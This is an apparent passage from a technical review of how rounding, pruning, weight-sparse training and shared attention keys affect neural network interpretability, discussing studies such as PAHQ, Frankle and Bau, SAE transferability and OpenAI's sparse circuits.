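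In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-2 with sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the search became much less accurate. ACDC looks for small effects, which 8-bit numbers can't always represent. In the 8-bit floating-point format they used, the numbers between 8 and 16 are 1 apart. If a component adds 0.4 to a running total of 8, the result rounds back to 8 and the component seems to have had no effect.

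Their solution, PAHQ, keeps the attention head under examination in 32 bits and runs the other heads in 8. When ACDC moves on to another connection, the high precision moves with it. Across three tasks, PAHQ was more than 40% better than plain 8-bit rounding at distinguishing the connections in known circuits from the others. On GPT-2, it also cut running time by about 80% and memory use by about 30% compared with ordinary ACDC.

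The same problem affects anyone who wants to study a deployed 8-bit or 4-bit model directly. If only the weights are rounded, they can easily avoid it by loading the rounded weights and doing all the arithmetic in 32 bits, as Gupta and colleagues did with their rounded retrieval heads. The model still has the deployed weights, but small effects no longer disappear during measurement. If the deployed model also rounds its activations, the model studied this way differs slightly from the one in use.

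### What carries over to the deployed model

Most findings about a full-precision language model should still hold after it is rounded to 8 bits. Nearly all the features Duan tested survived, and factual recall hardly changed. The exceptions, such as Phi-2's loss on film reviews, are specific enough to test for.

Whether a finding about the original model still holds at 4 bits depends on the kind of finding. Claims about where something happens, such as which layer and token a fact comes from, have a good chance of transferring if the quantised model still works well. So do labels for strongly activating units or features. Claims about size, such as the activation level at which a monitor raises an alarm or how much a head contributes to an answer, are less safe. Claims about weak features need checking one by one.

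Claims that something is absent from a model are the riskiest to carry over from full precision to 4-bit. Rounding can bring back unlearned knowledge, so a test that finds no trace of it in the full-precision model is not evidence about the 4-bit version, which has to be tested separately.

Checking a feature takes far less work than finding it did. An analyst can repeat Duan's test for that feature alone, comparing its activations directly as well as by correlation, since correlation alone would miss a change of scale. The test text should include many examples of what the feature detects, because a rare feature may not activate at all in a general sample. If the feature is meant for steering the model or detecting misuse, the analyst should also try that use on the rounded model. Duan's experiment didn't test this, so nobody can tell from its survival rates how many of the blurred features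 would still work well enough for such uses.

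## Removing or sharing weights: when a compressed network is easier to read

Rounding makes every weight less precise, while pruning sets many weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Pruning seems better for interpretability because a connection with a weight of zero needs no explanation. So far, the results depend mostly on whether engineers remove weights from a trained network or train one with very few nonzero weights.

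### Pruning an image classifier

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered three possibilities. Pruning might make a network clearer by removing clutter, make it harder to read by squeezing more concepts into fewer weights, or make no difference. They pruned the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 in repeated cycles. In each cycle they removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. (The paper says they removed the largest weights, but the method it cites removes the smallest.)

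They then matched units to visual concepts using the method that Zhou and colleagues had tried on AlexNet. In the last group of layers, which has 2,048 units, the number of units that matched a concept stayed about the same until fewer than 16.8% of the weights remained, which was also when accuracy began to fall. The number of matching units barely dropped until fewer than 10% of the weights remained. Removing weights that the network didn't need for accuracy preserved its concept detectors but didn't produce any more.

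The number of units that match a concept can stay steady while many of their labels change. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of those matched the same concept. So only about 55% of the original labels were still right. Retraining almost from the start may have caused much of this, and the paper doesn't report how labels change when an unpruned network is retrained the same way.

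Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used an automated score instead. It measures how well someone could predict which images activate a unit after seeing other images that do. In pruned versions of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, the score was almost unrelated to the share of weights removed (correlation 0.092).

But the score was also high for pruned networks that hadn't been retrained, even when their accuracy was about 0.1%, the same as guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Von Rad and Seuffert therefore doubt that it measures what people usually mean by interpretability. This result alone needn't count against the score, since a unit that responds to red is easy to predict even in a network that no longer works. A bigger problem is that the score was consistently low in the final layer, where each unit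 stands for one class and should be among the easiest to predict. Frankle and Bau used a different measure, so neither finding affects their result.

### Fewer weights in circuits of the same size

Readable units are only part of an explanation, because a person also has to work out how they combine. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether pruning makes circuits smaller in DeiT-III, an image-classifying transformer. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the model's weights, then trained it further to recover accuracy. For comparison, Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same further training. The extra training alone changed measures of single units and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features about as much as pruning did.

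For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's own decisions about that class when every other node stayed at its average activation. Most nodes are single units, and the rest are parts of attention heads. A typical circuit in the original model had about 11,100 of the model's 74,160 nodes.

The pruned models' circuits contained about 3 times fewer weights at 70% pruning and 9 times fewer at 90%, which is roughly what pruning would do to an otherwise unchanged circuit, since it leaves 30% or 10% of the weights throughout the model. The circuits had slightly more nodes than the original model's, by about 400 to 600. Part of this increase may come from the test, because pruned models' performance suffers more when nodes are fixed at their average values. Replacing the nodes' values with something other than their averages removed the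 difference for one of the models with 90% pruning, but none of Zhang's variations made the circuits reliably smaller.

Pruning also made the weights more modular. Zhang compared the separation between groups of units with that in shuffled copies, much as Filan and colleagues had done. The difference between the two doubled at 70% pruning. Someone looking only at the weights would have concluded that the model had become simpler.

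### Which features survive

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, used two methods to prune three small language models without retraining them. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of the activation it receives, and removes the lowest-ranked weights. Given a weight of 0.1 on an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.5 on an activation of 0.2, magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight first, while Wanda would remove the 0.5 weight first.

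In one study, researchers trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the original model and another on the pruned model. A feature counted as surviving if its direction in one SAE and a direction in the other were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Rare features survived much more often than frequent ones.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity before and after | Rarest fifth of features surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
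|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64.2 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 64.2 → 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to disturb frequent features because these depend on widely shared weights. But the same pattern could come from how they trained the SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same unpruned model from different random seeds shared only 1 to 4% of their features. At low levels of pruning, SAEs for the original and pruned models shared 50 to 80%, apparently because both started from the same seed. A rare feature gets few updates in training, so its direction may stay near that common starting point and match in both SAEs regardless of how pruning changed the model.

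Duan avoided this problem by using one fixed SAE for both versions of each model, and also found that frequent features were more vulnerable. So the pattern is probably real, but the size of the gap in the table is uncertain.

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features matter more to the model's output. They zeroed features one at a time and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. The average effects of the 100 best-preserved and 100 worst-preserved features differed by at most 1.2%, so the researchers conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance.

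This is weak evidence because of the test's baseline. As described, the test compares the model's normal output with its output after an SAE reconstruction, minus one feature, replaces the activation vector. In the unpruned models, the reconstruction misses 36 to 41% of the variation, and that error is present whichever feature the researchers zero. The error probably accounts for most of the measured change, which would hide real differences between features. Using the output from the full reconstruction as the baseline would fix this.

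### Pruning and rounding damage the same features

To compare pruning with 6-bit rounding, Duan pruned each model until its perplexity was about the same as the rounded version's. This required removing only 17.5% of the weights in Pythia-70M and 16.25% in Gemma-2-2B. Duan then listed the features that failed the 0.9 correlation test under each method, and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one.

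| Model | Features failing after rounding | Features failing after pruning | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 37.6% | 39.0% | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.7% | 61.4% | 0.79 | 0.37 |

Gemma's 0.79 is the highest value possible for two lists of these lengths. It means practically every feature that failed after rounding also failed after pruning, and pruning damaged others as well. Ranking the features by damage gives nearly the same order for both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in both models.

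Rounding and pruning change the weights in different ways, so the agreement suggests that a feature's vulnerability depends mostly on the feature. Duan attributes this to weak signals being easily lost, whatever disturbs them. If so, an analyst who knows which features are fragile under one method has a good idea of which to check under the other. This holds only for light pruning without retraining, and the doubts about Gemma's very high perplexity apply here too.

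### Keeping the original sparse autoencoder

Training a new SAE for every compressed model takes a lot of compute. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested whether it is necessary. They removed half the weights in the attention and MLP blocks of Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, then tried the original SAEs, pruned copies of them, and new ones trained on the pruned model.

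They measured how much of the variation in activations each SAE reconstructed and how well it kept facts separate. For example, they changed the features linked to a city's country and checked whether the model's answer about the country changed while its answers about the city's language and continent did not. The scores below are averages over six such attributes.

| SAE | Variation explained, MLP output | Separation, MLP output | Variation explained, residual stream | Separation, residual stream |
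|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63% | 0.61 | 87% | 0.70 |
| Original, 25% pruned | 63% | 0.57 | 87% | 0.70 |
| Original, 50% pruned | 54% | 0.49 | 83% | 0.68 |
| Newly trained | 75% | 0.36 | 88% | 0.67 |

The new SAEs reconstructed the activations better but were much worse at keeping facts separate in the MLP output. This may be because the published SAEs were better trained. Gupte and colleagues emphasise that a lightly pruned SAE performs about as well as a new one, but the original SAE needs no further work and did as well or better on nearly every measure here.

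However, an SAE can reconstruct a model's activations accurately even when the model no longer works. Borobia and colleagues applied a published SAE to Gemma 3 1B after removing half the model's weights with Wanda. The share of variation the SAE missed rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, and they describe such SAEs as still usable. But the pruned model had a perplexity of 34,020 (see the table above), which means it could no longer predict text.

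### Training with almost every weight at zero

Pruning a trained network leaves its units doing roughly what they did before. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from a team at OpenAI, instead limits the number of connections during training.

The limit on connections changes how a network can best store features. In the earlier example of superposition, features A, B and C shared two units, so a later unit had to connect to both to detect B. If B had its own unit, one connection would be enough. Spreading features over several units therefore uses more of the limited connections.

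The team trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has the weights 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0, and may keep only two. If a training step changes them to 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, the 0.3 is set to zero and the 0.4 stays. Because a zero weight can become nonzero again, the network can keep changing which connections it uses as it learns.

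Training starts with all the weights, and the limit on how many can be nonzero usually tightens over the first half. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The team also kept only the largest quarter of the activations in most parts of the network.

### Finding a sparse circuit

To find circuits, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Each node gets a switch, and an automatic search adjusts the switches to minimise

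task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

where k sets the penalty for each node. A node is a unit, a component of an attention head, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. Nodes that are off stay at their average activation. The search aims for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The size of the circuit is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

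The 16-fold reduction in circuit size comes from comparing a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicts code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary for their tasks as well as sufficient.

Zhang's result is a reason for caution about this comparison, because counting weights favours any network whose weights are mostly zero. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories and counted nodes instead. The sparse models' circuits were still smaller on two of three tasks. On the third, only some were smaller, and by less. So training with few nonzero weights can reduce the number of nodes a person has to understand, which pruning DeiT-III didn't do.

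### What a person can read in it

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one unit is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. The parts that do this have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit.

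Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This works only for lists of similar length. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one in 10, so the circuit can treat a long nested list as a flat one.

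The team used this to predict that the full model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new error is better evidence for an explanation than reproducing the answers used to find the circuit.

These are favourable examples. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. In more complicated tasks, concepts were often still spread across several nodes. Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they activate, like the average in the bracket circuit, so knowing when they are active isn't enough to understand them.

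### Size, cost and bridges

Making a model of a given size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, since more units are available and each has fewer connections. This fits the earlier finding that units are easier to read when there are enough of them for the features. It also means that the most readable networks here are wide and sparsely connected.

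The team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* defends the approach on the grounds that zero weights guarantee that no small leftover connections interfere with a circuit, but it calls the extra computation "a terrible cost".

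The team doesn't expect to train leading models this way, so it also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. It trained a sparse model alongside an already trained ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP block. Training rewards accurate translation and requires the models to work when activations cross from one to the other partway through.

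In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to translate the change for the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the bridges can carry some specific signals, but they don't yet show that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

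### When the circuit isn't what the model uses

Drori's main concern is that the search can find circuits that the full model doesn't use. In one test, the target was a nonsense rule in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned the rule. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

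Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every example used to search for circuits had two names of different genders. A circuit could therefore use the gender of the first name, as it should, or choose the opposite gender to the second name. With two men or two women, only the first rule works. The full model gave the right answer 81% of the time in such cases, but many of the circuits from 77 successful searches were almost always wrong.

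Some nodes also changed meaning. One responded to men's names in the full model, but in the circuit it responded to women's names with the opposite sign, so a label based on the circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

Drori set unused nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while the OpenAI team set them to their averages. Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful, but they would have required about 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. The problem comes from the search rather than from sparse training, and it affects some circuits more than others. The bracket circuit, for example, correctly predicted a mistake by the full model.

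### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters anywhere in the model's usual text, rather than on a chosen task. The researchers set the weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules for those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

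They then restored the weight only where a rule applied. Suppose removing a weight raises the prediction error by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.001. The rule then recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply should recover very little. The rule's score is the lower of the first percentage and 100% minus the second, so if the second is 10%, the rule scores 90%. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half the text.

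| Model | Weights passing on one new sample of text | Weights passing reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The rates cover only nonzero weights in the MLP blocks. The gap between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture and training text. The paper's summary gives a rate of 12 to 31% for sparse models, higher than the strictest test supports.

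One unit in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and most people would label it "digits". Some of its nine incoming weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers, a detail that a label for the whole unit leaves out.

Most nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. Some may have a role that the rules can't express, since the rules are based only on nearby words and can't represent ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Even a perfect rule shows only where a weight matters, not what it contributes there.

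### Sharing keys and values

Many recent language models also save memory by sharing parts of their attention heads. Each head in ordinary attention has its own queries, keys and values, but in grouped query attention several heads share the same keys and values and keep only their queries separate.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia models, whose attention heads don't share weights, with Qwen2.5 models, whose heads share some. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. This usually took far fewer removals in the Qwen models, which Venkatesh takes as evidence that their circuits are more concentrated.

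But removing a shared head in Qwen2.5-7B affects all seven query heads that use it, so the last column below shows the number of removals multiplied by seven.

| Task | Heads removed, Pythia-6.9B | Heads removed, Qwen2.5-7B | Query heads affected, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 28 | 6 | Up to 42 |
| Recalling facts the model knows | 4 | 1 | 7 |
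| Recalling facts known by every model in its family | 93 | 1 | 7 |

Counted this way, Qwen is clearly more concentrated on only the last task. The decisive head for names and facts was in Qwen2.5-7B's first layer, on which all later layers depend, so removing it may damage the model's general ability to process text rather than one circuit. Venkatesh found that removing heads in other layers did little harm, but testing the damaged model on ordinary text would be a better check.

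Venkatesh also compares different models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, rather than one model before and after sharing. The paper acknowledges that they differ in training data, vocabulary and training methods. Even if sharing concentrates circuits, that mainly helps people find the important part. A shared head that serves seven others could still be harder to explain than any of the separate heads it replaces.

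### When fewer weights help a reader

Suppose a unit responds to both cats and cars through 100 incoming weights. If pruning removes 70 of them and the unit still responds to both, there are fewer numbers to inspect, but the unit is just as hard to explain. If a limit on connections leads the network to use separate units for cats and cars, there is one more unit to study, but both are much easier to explain. Zhang's pruned models look like the first case, and the OpenAI circuits are often closer to the second.

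Training with few weights doesn't always make a network easier to read, though. Frankle and Bau retrained their pruned networks almost from the start and gained no readable units. Their networks had a fixed number of units, needed at least about a tenth of their weights to stay accurate, and couldn't change their available connections during a round of training. The OpenAI networks could be much wider, kept as little as a thousandth of their weights, and could change connections during training. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most, and the studies also measured different things.

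Small circuits don't always require sparse training. Arora and colleagues reproduced subject-verb agreement using a tiny fraction of an ordinary model's MLP units. But each of those units has thousands of incoming weights, so a person who knows which units matter still has a lot to untangle. Sparse training leaves few enough connections to read, but it takes so much computing power that it defeats the usual purpose of compression.
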